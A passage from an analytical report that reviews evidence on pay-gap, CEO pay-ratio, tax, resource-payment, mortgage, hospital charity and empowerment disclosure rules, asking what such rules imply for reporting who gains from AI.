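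*Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) followed about 25,000 employees of firms with 200 to 300 staff from 2013 to 2021. It found that the law narrowed the gender gap in hourly pay by 3 percentage points, or 19%, from a starting level of 16%. Women's pay did not change detectably. Men's pay ended up 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been, because employers gave them smaller increases in bonuses and, for a time, fewer promotions. There is no sign that men took actual pay cuts.

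The evidence is firmer for the effect on men's pay than for the narrowing of the gap. The effect on men's pay remained statistically significant when the researchers changed the range of firm sizes or used a different year to decide which firms the law covered. The narrowing of the gap did not always remain significant. With firms of 190 to 310 employees it just missed the usual standard, and with firms of 150 to 350 the estimate was also smaller. When the researchers repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs at other firm sizes, they found no significant effect, as expected if the law was responsible. They classified firms by their size in 2015, before anyone knew the cutoff, so that firms could not escape the study by shrinking. Nearly a third of the firms later crossed the cutoff, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

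The pay gaps that employers published hardly changed. The median gap averaged 12% in the first year and stayed between 12% and 13% afterwards, while the mean gap fell from about 14% to 13% in five years. The study could still detect an effect because it had a comparison group and followed the same people in the same jobs, whereas the published averages also change when people join or leave. After adjusting for new hires and departures, the study found a smaller narrowing that was no longer significant. The law therefore seems to have changed how employers paid their existing staff, but its effect on the gap across the whole workforce is less certain.

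Canadian provinces publish the salaries of named individuals. In 1996 British Columbia and Manitoba required universities to disclose the pay of everyone who earned more than $50,000, and Ontario did the same for those earning more than $100,000. Three more provinces followed between 2012 and 2016. *Pay Transparency and the Gender Gap* (Baker, Halberstam and colleagues, 2023) used records from 1989 to 2018 on about 50,000 academics to compare those who had a close colleague above the threshold with those in the same province who did not.

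Disclosure narrowed the gap by 1.2 to 2 percentage points, depending on whom the researchers counted as a close colleague. The margins of error were about 0.8 and 1.2 points respectively. The gap was roughly 6% when the first laws passed, so disclosure cut it by 20% to 30%. When the researchers allowed each department to follow its own trend, the estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.3 points but remained statistically significant.

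It is less clear whose pay changed. When the researchers followed individual academics, men's pay fell 1.7% to 3.4% behind that of unaffected colleagues. Women's pay stayed level in one version of the analysis and fell 2.2% in the other. But when the analysis also captured changes in who worked in each department, both men's and women's pay rose, and women's rose more. Departments may have hired fewer junior staff after disclosure, which would raise average pay without anyone getting a raise. Baker, Halberstam and colleagues (2019) concluded in an earlier version of the study that disclosure lowered salaries on average, but the later results show that this depends on the method.

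Some women clearly got raises. Several universities investigated their own pay gaps and then gave all female academics a one-off increase, or set aside money for people whose pay was unusually low. As far as Baker and colleagues know, all these reviews took place in provinces that already had a disclosure law. The gap also narrowed more at unionised universities, perhaps because unions could use the figures to make demands on everyone's behalf.

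### Why Austria's reports had no effect

Austria phased in its pay disclosure law from 2011, starting with firms that had more than 1,000 employees and reaching those with more than 150 in 2014. Every two years, each firm must report men's and women's average or median pay for each occupational group in its collective agreement. Employees can read the report but may not share it outside the company.

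In *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023) compared firms with 150 to 225 employees to firms with 75 to 149. They had social security records for 1.2 million workers, far more than the British study, so they could have detected a small effect. They found no significant change in men's or women's pay and ruled out, with 95% confidence, that the law had narrowed the gap by more than 0.4 points. Including larger firms did not change the conclusion.

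Employers did comply. In a survey of works councils, which represent employees, 71% of respondents found the reports informative and 63% found them useful. Gulyas and colleagues suggest several other reasons why pay did not change. Women in Austria tend to work for lower-paying firms, which accounts for about 10 points of the gap, and they can't use a secret report to find a better-paying employer. Within a firm and occupation, the gap may be too small to prompt anyone to ask for a raise. Workers may also lack the bargaining power to get one, since the law doesn't require employers to act on their reports.

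The Austrian study could also have missed changes in pay at the top. The social security records cap earnings, at €4,860 a month in 2016, so the researchers left out the roughly 6% of observations above the cap. Managers were also exempt from the reports. In Britain, the slowdown in men's pay came partly from bonuses and promotions. If Austrian firms had held back the pay of well-paid men in the same way, the data would have missed some of that effect.

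### Does it matter who can see the figures?

The table compares the four laws. The changes are in percentage points. They are not exactly comparable because the British study measured hourly pay, the Austrian study daily pay and the Canadian study basic annual salaries.

| | Denmark | Great Britain | Canadian universities | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the figures | Staff representatives | Everyone | Everyone, though not always online | Employees |
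| What they see | Pay by gender and occupation | A few standard figures per employer | Salaries of named individuals | Pay by gender and occupation |
| Easy to compare employers | No | Yes | Partly, the reader must work out the gap | No |
| Firms or staff compared | Firms with 35–50 and 20–34 staff | Firms with 250–300 and 200–249 staff | Academics with and without a close colleague above the threshold | Firms with 150–225 and 75–149 staff |
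| Change in the gap | −2 | −3 | −1.2 to −2 | None found, −0.4 at most |
| Men's pay | Grew more slowly | Grew more slowly | Grew more slowly for the same individuals | No significant change |
| Women's pay | Not the main cause | No significant change | Depends on the method | No significant change |

There is some evidence that publicity puts pressure on employers. Blundell and colleagues matched the published pay gaps to surveys by the polling company YouGov, which ranked 1,342 brands by reputation. Companies with a gap one standard deviation wider ranked about nine places lower among women and ten places lower as somewhere to work, which is a small drop in such a long list. They also found that firms that advertised heavily closed up to 34% of their gap, while firms that advertised little did not close theirs at all, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant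 and could be due to chance.

Job applicants may care more than the public does. The British study combines two earlier ones, including Blundell's *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (2021). That research found that women looking for work would accept 4.9% less pay on average to avoid an employer with a large gap, according to LSE's *Gender pay gap closes by one fifth after reporting introduced* (2021). The gap did not affect men's willingness to take a job. An employer that wants to attract women therefore has a reason to narrow its gap, but it can do so cheaply by holding back men's pay.

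The Ontario universities most in the public eye responded most strongly to pay disclosure, according to a study by Elizabeth Lyons and Laurina Zhang described in the Strategic Management Society's *Salary transparency with low monitoring costs helps close the gender pay gap*. Lyons and Zhang also argue that disclosure works better when the public can easily check salaries. Ontario put its list online, but academics' salaries in British Columbia became searchable only in 2008, after journalists at the *Vancouver Sun* filed a freedom of information request.

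Publicity does not explain all the results, though. Danish and Austrian firms both kept their figures internal and broke them down by occupation, but the gap narrowed only in Denmark. Simplicity doesn't explain the difference either. Disclosure narrowed the gap both in Britain, where employers publish a single headline percentage, and in Ontario, where readers have to work out the gap from thousands of individual salaries. The Danish result also suggests that disclosure can narrow the gap even when people can't compare employers.

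Penalties are unlikely to explain the difference in results, because none of the four laws punished an employer for having a wide pay gap. Britain's equality regulator can seek an unlimited fine against a firm that fails to publish, and Austria can also fine firms that don't produce a report. Nearly all employers in both countries filed, but the results differed.

Four laws are too few to separate the effect of publicity from other differences between these countries, such as the size of the firms and how they set pay. Publicity probably helps, but it seems neither necessary nor certain to work. Gulyas and colleagues favour making reports public for this reason, but note that the Danish result remains a puzzle.

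### Who kept the money

The pay gap can narrow without women earning more. Before the British law, men at the firms it would cover earned about £16 an hour and women about £13.50. A 2.9% reduction in men's pay, roughly 47p an hour, narrows this gap by nearly a fifth even if women's pay stays the same. The employer keeps the 47p, at least at first. In a firm with 125 men who each work 1,800 hours a year, that adds up to about £106,000 a year.

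Blundell and colleagues had no reliable data on profits, so they could not tell whether British owners ended up better off. Bennedsen and colleagues examined profits in Denmark. They found that the wage bill fell but profits did not rise, probably because productivity also fell. If men worked less hard after smaller raises, the law may have left them worse off without making anyone much richer.

The same could happen with a report on AI. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example had to publish the difference between the raises it gave its engineers and its claims handlers. It could eliminate the difference by cancelling the engineers' raise. The published figure would improve, but staff as a whole would receive less. Readers would see this if the report also gave the amount each group received.

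### The chief executive's pay

In 2018 most listed US companies began publishing the ratio of their chief executive's annual pay to that of the median employee, the one in the middle when all are ranked by pay. Congress had required the disclosure in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Large listed companies in the UK have had to publish a similar comparison since 2020.

Companies had already disclosed chief executives' pay for decades, sometimes with the opposite of the intended effect. Gulyas and colleagues cite two studies in which executives who had earned less than average got a raise after disclosure. Baker and colleagues cite a study which found that university presidents' salaries in Ontario rose relative to other public-sector pay after the 1996 law. Executives who learn what others earn can use the information to negotiate. The pay ratio instead compares the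 chief executive's pay with that of the company's own staff.

Investors, customers and boards seem to have responded to pay ratios. *Do Equity Markets Care about Income Inequality?* (Pan, Pikulina and colleagues, 2022) found that share prices reacted less favourably at companies that disclosed higher ratios, and that investors who dislike inequality moved their money elsewhere. In experiments by Mohan, Schlager and colleagues (2018), shoppers were less willing to buy from a retailer with a high ratio. *Does Sensationalism Affect Executive Compensation?* (Chang, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) found that boards reduced chief executives' total pay relative to a comparison group once the disclosure rule applied.

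Cutting executive pay does little for other employees, even if the company gives them the money. If a company with 50,000 employees cut its chief executive's annual pay by $1 million and divided the money equally among the staff, each would get $20 a year.

The ratio is also easy to misread, because it depends on who counts as an employee. Suppose a company pays its chief executive $10 million a year. Of its other 101 employees, 55 work in a warehouse for $25,000 and 46 work in an office for $75,000. The median employee works in the warehouse, so the ratio is 400 to 1. If the company then replaces ten warehouse employees with agency workers, only 45 remain, so the median employee now works in the office. The ratio falls to 133 to 1, although nobody who stayed got a raise. It would fall just as much if the company replaced the ten workers with AI.

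US rules give companies several choices in how they calculate their pay ratio. A company can count its staff on any day in the last three months of its financial year and estimate the median from a sample. It can leave out some overseas staff, up to 5% of the workforce, and usually keep the same median employee for three years. It cannot convert part-time pay to a full-time equivalent, so a supermarket chain with many part-time staff tends to report a higher ratio than a bank even if both pay the same hourly wage. Following one company over several years is more informative than ranking companies, as long as the company has not changed its method or outsourced staff.

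### Lower pay, resignations and resentment

Employers may cut a published salary that looks outrageous, even if it was justified. In 2010 California made cities post their employees' pay online. Mas (2017), in *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?*, compared top city managers whose pay became public with managers in cities that had already published salaries. Pay fell by about 7% in the cities that were newly disclosing it, and the resignation rate rose by 75%. A 75% increase would raise a rate of 4% a year to 7%.

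The cuts were larger where managers earned a lot, but not where they earned more than the city's circumstances would predict. Officials therefore seem to have responded to the size of the salary rather than to evidence that a manager was overpaid. Baker and colleagues also describe the California cuts as a response to public anger. Taxpayers save money when a manager accepts lower pay, but may be worse off if the manager resigns and a less capable one takes over.

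Transparency can also reduce ordinary workers' wages. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson explain this with a bargaining model. Suppose ten employees each earn $50,000 and the best of them asks for $55,000. Agreeing costs the employer $5,000 if salaries are secret, but could cost $50,000 if the others will find out and demand the same. Transparency therefore gives the employer a good reason to refuse, and the employee, knowing this, may ask for less.

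A test of the model used 13 US state laws, passed between 2004 and 2016, that protected workers' right to discuss their pay. Wages fell by about 2%, according to a news summary, *Do pay transparency laws raise wages?*. The model predicts a smaller fall where a union already negotiates for everyone, because workers there had little individual bargaining power to lose. These laws let colleagues talk to each other but did not require employers to publish anything, so their effect may not apply to public reporting. An earlier study by Kim, cited by Baker and colleagues, found that women with degrees earned more in states with such laws. Both results could be true, since some women could gain while the average worker lost.

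Staff may also work differently once they know what others earn. Baker and colleagues review a field experiment at a large company in which employees put in less effort and were more likely to leave if they thought their peers earned more. They worked harder if they thought their managers earned more, perhaps because they hoped for promotion. In another study, academics in California paid below their department's median became less satisfied after learning what their colleagues earned.

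In Austria, the share of workers leaving their employer each year fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 9%, at firms that had to write pay reports. Gulyas and colleagues suggest that some staff had suspected unfair pay and found the figures reassuring. If so, the reports had an effect even though they didn't change pay.

### New rules that require employers to act

Governments have begun to combine disclosure with a duty to act on wide pay gaps. The EU Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, gave member states until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. Employers with at least 150 workers must file their first reports by 7 June 2027. After that, those with 250 or more will report every year and those with 150 to 249 every three years. Employers with 100 to 149 workers start in 2031.

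The directive combines features of the British and Austrian laws. A national body will publish each employer's overall pay gap, its gap in bonuses and the share of women in each quarter of its pay scale, so the public can compare employers. The employer will also give its workers and their representatives the details they need to challenge unfair pay, in a breakdown that compares the pay of men and women who do the same work or work of equal value.

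If an employer reports a gap of at least 5% in any category of workers, cannot justify it on objective, gender-neutral grounds and does not correct it within six months of the report, it must also carry out a pay assessment with workers' representatives. They must look for the causes and agree on measures to fix them. This addresses one weakness that Gulyas and colleagues identified in Austria, where employees had to challenge unequal pay themselves. The directive also gives workers the right to request average pay levels in their category and requires employers to tell applicants the starting pay or pay range.

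Employers could still get their pay gaps below 5% by holding back men's pay, as British firms did. An employer that puts higher-paid men and lower-paid women in different categories may also report a small gap in each. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring categories to be based on objective criteria such as skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions. It is too early to know whether the directive narrows pay gaps, because the first reports are not due until 2027.

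Britain and Australia are also starting to require more than publication. The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 gives ministers the power to make employers with at least 250 staff publish plans for narrowing their pay gaps. This is a weaker requirement than the EU's joint assessment if employers can write the plans alone. Under an Australian law passed in 2025, employers with 500 or more staff must choose gender equality targets and either meet them or show progress within three years. If men's pay grows more slowly under these rules too, researchers will need to track the amount women are paid, because the percentage gap alone would make the rules look successful.

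## What disclosure of taxes, resource payments, loans and charity changed

Pay reports show how an employer divides money among its own staff. A report on who gains from AI would also have to cover customers, suppliers and governments, and several existing reporting duties cover such outsiders. Mining companies publish what they pay to governments, multinationals report their tax country by country, and US lenders disclose who gets their mortgages. US hospitals report their charity care, Brazilian companies publish how they divide their value added, and South African companies get a score for sharing ownership and business with black citizens. The evidence on whether disclosure changed conduct is fairly good for resource payments, tax and mortgages, but thin for the other three.

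### Payments for oil, gas and minerals

Oil, gas and mining companies pay royalties, licence fees and signing bonuses to the countries where they operate. Where officials are corrupt or lack expertise, companies can often underpay. The EU in 2013 and Canada in 2014 passed laws that require extractive companies to publish these payments every year, broken down by government body, project and type of payment. Audit firms check the reports.

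Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment*, tested whether companies paid more once they had to disclose their payments. The duty started at different times between 2014 and 2017, depending on a company's home country, and many competitors from other countries never had to comply. Rauter compared disclosing and non-disclosing companies that extracted the same kind of resource in the same host country in the same year. The payment figures came from 13 host countries' reports, which cover the years before and after the duty began.

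Companies that disclosed their payments increased them by about 12%. The increase was roughly three times as large in the most corrupt host countries as in the others. It was also larger among companies that campaign groups had already targeted or that newspapers often wrote about. Since the laws set no penalty for paying little, fear of a public accusation probably explains much of the change.

The companies' new investment in host countries also fell by 28% relative to companies that did not have to disclose, and they became about 10 percentage points less likely to bid for an African oil or gas licence. The total number of bids stayed the same, so competitors took their place. When a licence went to a non-disclosing company instead of a disclosing one, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points. The host country also missed out on higher payments, because the non-disclosing companies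 had not raised theirs.

The 28% compares the change in investment at disclosing companies with the change at non-disclosing ones, so it does not measure the fall in total investment. Non-disclosing companies invested more after the duty began, partly by taking projects that others had given up. If disclosing companies cut investment by 14% and non-disclosing companies raised it by 14%, the method would show a difference of 28 points even if the total had not changed. The bidding data behind the licence results cover only 36 auctions and 31 companies, and the fall in licences won narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

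Rauter blames the distortion on the rule's uneven coverage rather than on disclosure itself. The French oil company Total agreed and asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to impose equivalent requirements on American companies. The SEC adopted a weaker rule in December 2020. Commissioner Lee (2020) objected that it let companies combine payments to the point where investors and anti-corruption groups could not see what they needed to know. Commissioner Roisman (2020) thought the rule struck a reasonable balance between disclosure and competitive harm, and hoped Congress would stop using disclosure to "effect social policy". If only some competing AI developers had to report the gains from AI, business could also move to the others.

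### Profit and tax in each country

Multinationals can lower their tax by recording profits in low-tax countries, often through payments between their own subsidiaries. Country-by-country reporting is meant to expose this by showing profit, tax, revenue and staff numbers together for each country. A subsidiary with $100 million of profit and no employees, for example, then looks suspicious.

Since 2016, multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million have had to file such reports privately with tax offices, which share them with one another. In *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, Joshi (2020) compared companies above this threshold with those below it. Joshi found that filing raised the effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) by 1 to 2 percentage points. It had a limited effect on the shifting of income between countries, which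 appeared only from 2018.

Governments wanted companies to report profits where they did business, but some companies kept profits in low-tax subsidiaries and made those subsidiaries look more genuine. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) examined subsidiaries in six European countries with favourable tax rules, including Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. If a subsidiary's parent had to file country-by-country reports, its tangible assets rose by about 2 percentage points more as a share of total assets, and its staff costs rose by about 5% more. The researchers detected no change in the companies' total investment, so at least some of the assets and jobs had probably moved from other countries.

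The reports may even have cost some governments revenue. Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler (2026), in *Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?*, point out that a report shows how much profit a company has in a tax haven, but not where that profit came from. Suppose a company moves €100 million to a zero-tax haven from a country with a 30% tax rate and another €100 million from a country with a 15% rate. Once tax offices can see the €200 million, the company reduces it to €150 million to avoid an audit. Because each euro moved from the high-tax country saves twice as much tax, the company might now move €120 million from there and only €30 million from the other. The haven's total would fall by a quarter, but the high-tax country would lose €36 million in tax instead of €30 million.

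Doeleman and colleagues found this pattern in data on more than 45,000 subsidiaries. After private reporting began, profitability fell in tax havens and high-tax countries, but rose in low-tax countries that are not havens. They estimate that Germany lost about 1.8% of the corporate tax it had collected from the affected subsidiaries. They also review a study by Hugger, which found that some companies kept their reported revenue just under €750 million to avoid filing. Another study, by Nessa and colleagues, found no significant effect on US multinationals, perhaps because the US tax authority already had much of the information.

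### Does it help to publish the tax reports?

EU banks have had to publish country-by-country figures since the 2014 financial year, allowing a first comparison with private filing. Overesch and Wolff found that effective tax rates rose by 2.5 percentage points at multinational banks relative to domestic ones, and by 3.7 points at those with activities in tax havens. These figures come from a working paper, as reported in *New Report Finds Tax Transparency Is Not Just Ethical* (Miller, 2018), a blog post for a think tank that supports public reporting. According to Doeleman and colleagues, a different team, including Joshi, found no robust rise in banks' tax rates.

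Banks also closed some of their haven subsidiaries. *Banks' tax disclosure, financial secrecy, and tax haven heterogeneity* (Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane, 2025) compared 31 banks with 29 insurance groups that did not yet have to make the same disclosures. The banks cut the number of their haven subsidiaries by about a third relative to the insurers. They left very small havens and places that combined low tax with financial secrecy, but not the larger havens with real economies. A bank may lose little by closing a subsidiary on a small island if it keeps the one that handles most of its profits, so the number of closures is a poor guide to the tax recovered.

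The estimates for banks are larger than Joshi's 1 to 2 points, but this doesn't show that publication works better than private filing. Banks were under unusual political pressure after the financial crisis, and they can move financial assets between countries more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory. Doeleman and colleagues conclude that either kind of reporting had a modest overall effect on tax payments.

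The EU has since extended the publication requirement to large multinationals in other industries. The law passed in 2021, and most companies publish their first reports in 2026. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) used data up to 2023 to examine whether listed European companies changed their behaviour in advance. On average, companies above the €750 million threshold did not change their tax rates relative to smaller ones. In energy, utilities and real estate, which were getting more media attention, tax rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Large banks were exempt from the new law because they already published reports, though less detailed ones, and their tax rates fell by more than 7 points. Soffe and Incerti suggest that campaigners had turned their attention to other industries.

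These industry results are less certain than a clear average effect would be, because examining several groups can turn up a difference in one of them by chance, but they held up with several comparison groups. A global minimum tax, agreed in the same year and with the same revenue threshold, is another possible cause, but it also applied to the banks, whose tax rates fell. An important gap for AI is that the study excludes technology and media companies, because some countries had introduced and then withdrawn special taxes on digital services at around the same time.

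Early reports under the EU law are often incomplete. Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta (2026), in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*, collected 164 reports that companies published under Romania's version, the first to take effect. They estimate that only 20% of the non-EU multinationals covered by the law had published anything, and Romania has no specific penalty for not publishing. Of the published reports, 38% were incomplete, and most of these covered Romania alone. In 35 reports, the subsidiary said its parent company had not provided the rest of the group's figures. This can be legal, because the EU cannot force a foreign parent to share them. Another 21 used a clause that lets companies delay publishing commercially sensitive figures.

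Even a complete report may not show where a company earned most of its profits. The law requires separate figures for each EU country and for each country on an EU list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. A company can combine all other countries in a single line, including its home country if that is outside the EU. In the Romanian reports, that line contained 71% of profits.

Reporting has not improved much since then. Fair Tax Mark, which certifies companies for responsible tax conduct, rates reports from 650 multinationals up to September 2026 on its page *public country-by-country reporting (pcbcr)*. About 40% of the companies gave figures only for the country where they filed. Of the 93 technology companies, 56% made at least a solid attempt to follow the law, compared with 37% of US companies across all industries.

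Australia requires more detail, as Apple's figures show. Apple's subsidiary in Romania published figures for Romania only. Under the Australian rule, Apple reported nearly $37 billion of income in Singapore, taxed at 9.4%, according to FACT Coalition's *Australia Releases First Country-by-Country Tax Reports* (2026). Almost 90% of Apple's revenue there came from other Apple companies. Singapore is not on the EU's list, so even a complete EU report could have included these profits in the combined line. FACT Coalition, which campaigns for tax transparency, also cites Becton Dickinson, a medical manufacturer that reported $266 million of profit but no employees in the Cayman Islands.

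Microsoft, which develops AI and sells it through its cloud business, was among the first companies to report in Australia. Its report can help show which governments receive tax on its profits, but not how much of those profits comes from AI. Australia released the reports only on 12 November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will change how much tax companies pay.

### Mortgage data with a regulator behind them

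US lenders have disclosed their mortgage lending under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act since the 1970s. Since 1990 the data have included each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the lender approved the loan. Bank regulators check the data for accuracy, and anyone can download them. The public version omits credit scores, so a gap in approval rates between black and white applicants is a reason to investigate a lender but does not prove discrimination.

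The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 gives banks a reason to care about the figures. Regulators examine each bank every three to five years and give it credit for loans in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. The credit helps a bank win approval for a merger or expansion, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Effects of CRA on Mortgage Lending in Philadelphia market* (2017) explains. Community groups also use the mortgage data to oppose mergers or negotiate promises of more lending. Lenders that don't take deposits must also disclose their mortgages, but the Act doesn't cover them.

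A neighbourhood qualifies if its median family income is below 80% of the median for the metropolitan area, according to a research summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 2014 officials redrew the area around Philadelphia, which changed the median, and many neighbourhoods lost their eligibility though their residents were no richer. *Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone* (Ding and Nakamura, 2020) found that the banks covered by the Act then made over 10% fewer home-purchase loans in those neighbourhoods.

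The banks had to disclose their loans in these neighbourhoods both before and after 2014, and lost only the credit towards their examinations. The fall in lending therefore shows the effect of that credit separately from the effect of publishing data. The effect of publishing data without the Act is much harder to determine, because lenders across the country started disclosing at about the same time.

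*Don't Know What You Got Till It's Gone* also reports that other lenders made up about half the lost loans. If banks had made 1,000 loans in the affected neighbourhoods, they would have made at least 100 fewer after the change, and other lenders would have made about 50 more. The replacement loans were riskier, and they cost borrowers more because they more often carried government insurance from the Federal Housing Administration.

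Eligibility is a rough measure of need, and banks seem to take advantage of this. *Bank adaptation to neighborhood change* used mortgage data from 2004 to 2011, when a neighbourhood's eligibility was fixed for a decade even if the neighbourhood changed quickly. Banks approved loans more often in the neighbourhoods that were improving fastest. This preference was stronger where loans earned credit under the Community Reinvestment Act, and applications there were 2% to 13% less likely to fail. A bank could therefore earn credit by lending to a well-paid couple moving into a poor area while lending nothing to long-standing residents nearby.

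Supporters sometimes cite much larger figures. NCRC, a coalition of community groups, counts more than $2 trillion in loans and investments since 1996 by banks with obligations under the Act. That total includes what the banks would have lent without the Act. If the Philadelphia result applied everywhere, the Act would account for roughly a tenth of the total, before subtracting loans that other lenders would have made instead.

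### Charity care at non-profit hospitals

Most non-profit hospitals in the US pay no federal income tax, and in return they are supposed to benefit their communities. Since the 2009 tax year they have had to report that benefit on Schedule H of Form 990, their public tax return. The schedule covers charity care, which is free or discounted care for patients who cannot pay, and losses on patients insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. It also covers training, research and community health programmes.

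Federal law sets no minimum for any of these. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires non-profit hospitals to have a written policy on financial help and to assess their community's health needs every three years. A hospital can owe a $50,000 tax for skipping the assessment, but not for providing very little charity care. The tax authority periodically reviews hospitals' community benefits, but nobody has to audit the schedule itself.

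There is no convincing evidence that the schedule increased charity care. *Community Benefit Spending By Tax-Exempt Hospitals Changed Little After ACA* (Young, Flaherty and colleagues, 2018) found that total community benefit rose from 7.6% of hospitals' operating expenses in 2010 to 8.1% in 2014. This rise does not isolate the effect of reporting, because all non-profit hospitals started filing at about the same time and the expansion of Medicaid in 2014 changed how many patients needed charity care. A patient who gains insurance no longer needs free treatment, so charity care can fall while patients become better off.

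For-profit hospitals do not file Schedule H, but they seem to provide more charity care relative to their size. Bai, Zare and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of hospital in *Analysis Suggests Government And Nonprofit Hospitals' Charity Care Is Not Aligned With Their Favorable Tax Treatment*, using the cost reports that both send to Medicare, the public programme for older people. In 2018, non-profit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 of expenses on charity care, and for-profit hospitals spent $3.80. A public report and a tax exemption therefore did not guarantee more charity care, though the comparison doesn't show that reporting failed, because the two kinds of hospital may serve different areas.

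The total on Schedule H can also rise without anyone receiving more care. Suppose a hospital spends $50 million treating Medicaid patients, receives $40 million for it and reports a benefit of $10 million. If poor supply management raises its costs to $55 million, the reported benefit rises to $15 million. Similarly, if an AI developer reported the cost of running its free service as a public benefit, the figure would rise whenever its models became less efficient.

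### Brazil's value added statements

Brazil's requirement is the closest existing match to a report on how a company divides what it produces. A law passed in December 2007 has required listed companies to publish a value added statement every year since 2008. The statement covers all of a company's value added, while the other duties described here each cover a single kind of payment or service. It is part of the company's audited accounts. The securities regulator can penalise a company that doesn't file it, but no tax, fine or contract depends on how the company divides the money.

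Little research has examined whether publishing the split changed it. Accounting researchers have mainly used the statements to describe how the split differs between industries or to test whether the figures help to explain share prices. Measuring the effect of publication would require a comparison group, which is hard to find under Brazil's law. All listed companies started publishing the statement in the same year, during the global financial crisis. The same law also began Brazil's move to international accounting standards, so changes in a company's figures after 2008 might reflect the new accounting rules. Unlisted companies did not have to publish the statement, but they differ from listed ones in many other ways.

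British experience suggests that companies soon stop publishing value added statements if they are voluntary. A committee of the accounting profession recommended the statement in *The Corporate Report* in 1975, when unions were strong and the government was trying to limit pay rises. Many large companies published one over the next few years, but most had stopped by the late 1980s. Brazil's legal duty has kept companies publishing, but it hasn't shown that readers use the figures to bargain for a larger share.

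A company can also change its reported split by reorganising. Suppose its value added is R$100 million, of which it pays R$60 million to staff. It then moves cleaners and drivers who earn R$20 million to an outside contractor, which charges the company that amount. The contractor's bill counts as a purchase, so value added falls to R$80 million and the staff's share falls from 60% to 50%. The same people still earn R$60 million in total, but someone comparing the two statements could easily conclude that workers had lost out to the owners.

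### South Africa's empowerment scores

South Africa offers companies a large commercial reward for the figures they report. After apartheid, which had kept most black South Africans out of ownership and skilled work, the government adopted a policy called broad-based black economic empowerment. Under a 2003 law and later codes, a company earns points for black ownership, black managers, training, purchases from black-owned suppliers and spending on social projects. Officially accredited agencies check larger companies' evidence and issue a certificate with a level from 1, the best, to 8. Companies with too few points get no level.

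Public contracts show how much a good score can be worth. Under the rules that applied until January 2023, a bid for most contracts of up to R50 million could earn 80 points for price and 20 for the empowerment score. If *P* is the bid and *P*₀ the lowest acceptable bid, the points for price were:

80 × (1 − (*P* − *P*₀) / *P*₀)

Suppose a company with no score made the lowest bid for a job, R10 million, and a level 1 company bid R12 million. The company with no score would have got 80 points. The level 1 company would have got 64 for price and 20 for its score, winning with 84. It could have bid almost R12.5 million and still won. Since 2023, public bodies have had more freedom to decide what earns the 20 points.

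The scores also affect companies that never work for the government, because a company's score depends partly on its suppliers' levels. R100 spent with a level 1 supplier counts as R135, but with a level 8 supplier it counts as R10. A mining company that needs a good score for its licence therefore has a reason to press its caterers and equipment suppliers to improve their scores, and they can press their own suppliers.

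Some South African companies fake black ownership, a practice known as fronting. A company might register its gardener as a shareholder without telling him, or give a black partner 51% of the shares while a side agreement sends the profits to someone else. A 2013 law made fronting a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines of up to 10% of turnover for companies, and set up a commission to investigate it. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the cancellation of a R3.5 billion contract to supply locomotives to the state passenger railway. The lower court had found that the winning bidder, Swifambo, was a front for a foreign manufacturer.

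Genuine ownership doesn't always bring a gain either. Investors with little capital often borrow to buy their shares. If a group borrows R100 million at 10% interest and the shares pay R10 million a year in dividends, all the dividends go to interest, and the investors gain only if the shares rise in value. The codes allow for this by basing some of the ownership points on the value of the shares minus the debt. Critics also argue that a few well-connected investors have received much of the benefit.

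Since the policy began, many large companies have sold shares to black investors, appointed black managers and changed suppliers, and the scores gave them good reason to. Research has concentrated on how ownership deals affected share prices and profits, and the findings are mixed. There is much less evidence on how much black workers, owners and suppliers gained because of the scores.

### What the six cases have in common

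Country-by-country reporting has two rows in the table because companies file some reports privately and publish others.

| Duty | Public or private | Who checks the figures | Consequence attached | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource payments, EU and Canada | Public | Audit firms | Bad publicity, but no penalty for paying little | Payments up about 12%, with some investment moving to companies that don't disclose |
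| Tax by country, private reports | Tax offices only | Tax offices can investigate | Higher risk of a tax audit | Tax rates up 1 to 2 points, with some assets and jobs moving to low-tax countries |
| Tax by country, public reports | Public | Usually no full audit | Bad publicity, with light penalties in most EU countries | Mixed for banks, and no average effect on other companies before publication |
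| US mortgages and the Community Reinvestment Act | Public | Bank regulators | Counts when a bank wants to merge or expand | Banks lent over 10% less where the credit disappeared |
| US hospitals' community benefit | Public | Tax authority reviews, no audit of the schedule | No minimum amount of charity care | No clear rise in charity care |
| Brazil's value added statement | Public | Auditors | None for how a company divides its value added | Little research |
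| South Africa's empowerment scores | Certificates shown to customers and public bodies | Accredited agencies | Better chance of winning contracts | Ownership changed, some of it only on paper, with little evidence on who gained |

Companies seem most likely to change when someone who uses the figures can cost them money. The Philadelphia study is the best evidence for this because the disclosure stayed the same and only the consequence changed. Tax rates also rose when only tax offices saw the reports, so the user does not have to be the public. Mining companies paid more although the law did not punish low payments, and those with most to fear from campaigners reacted most, so the consequence does not have to be official either. Auditing makes figures more reliable, but there is no sign in Brazil's audited statements that it changes conduct by itself.

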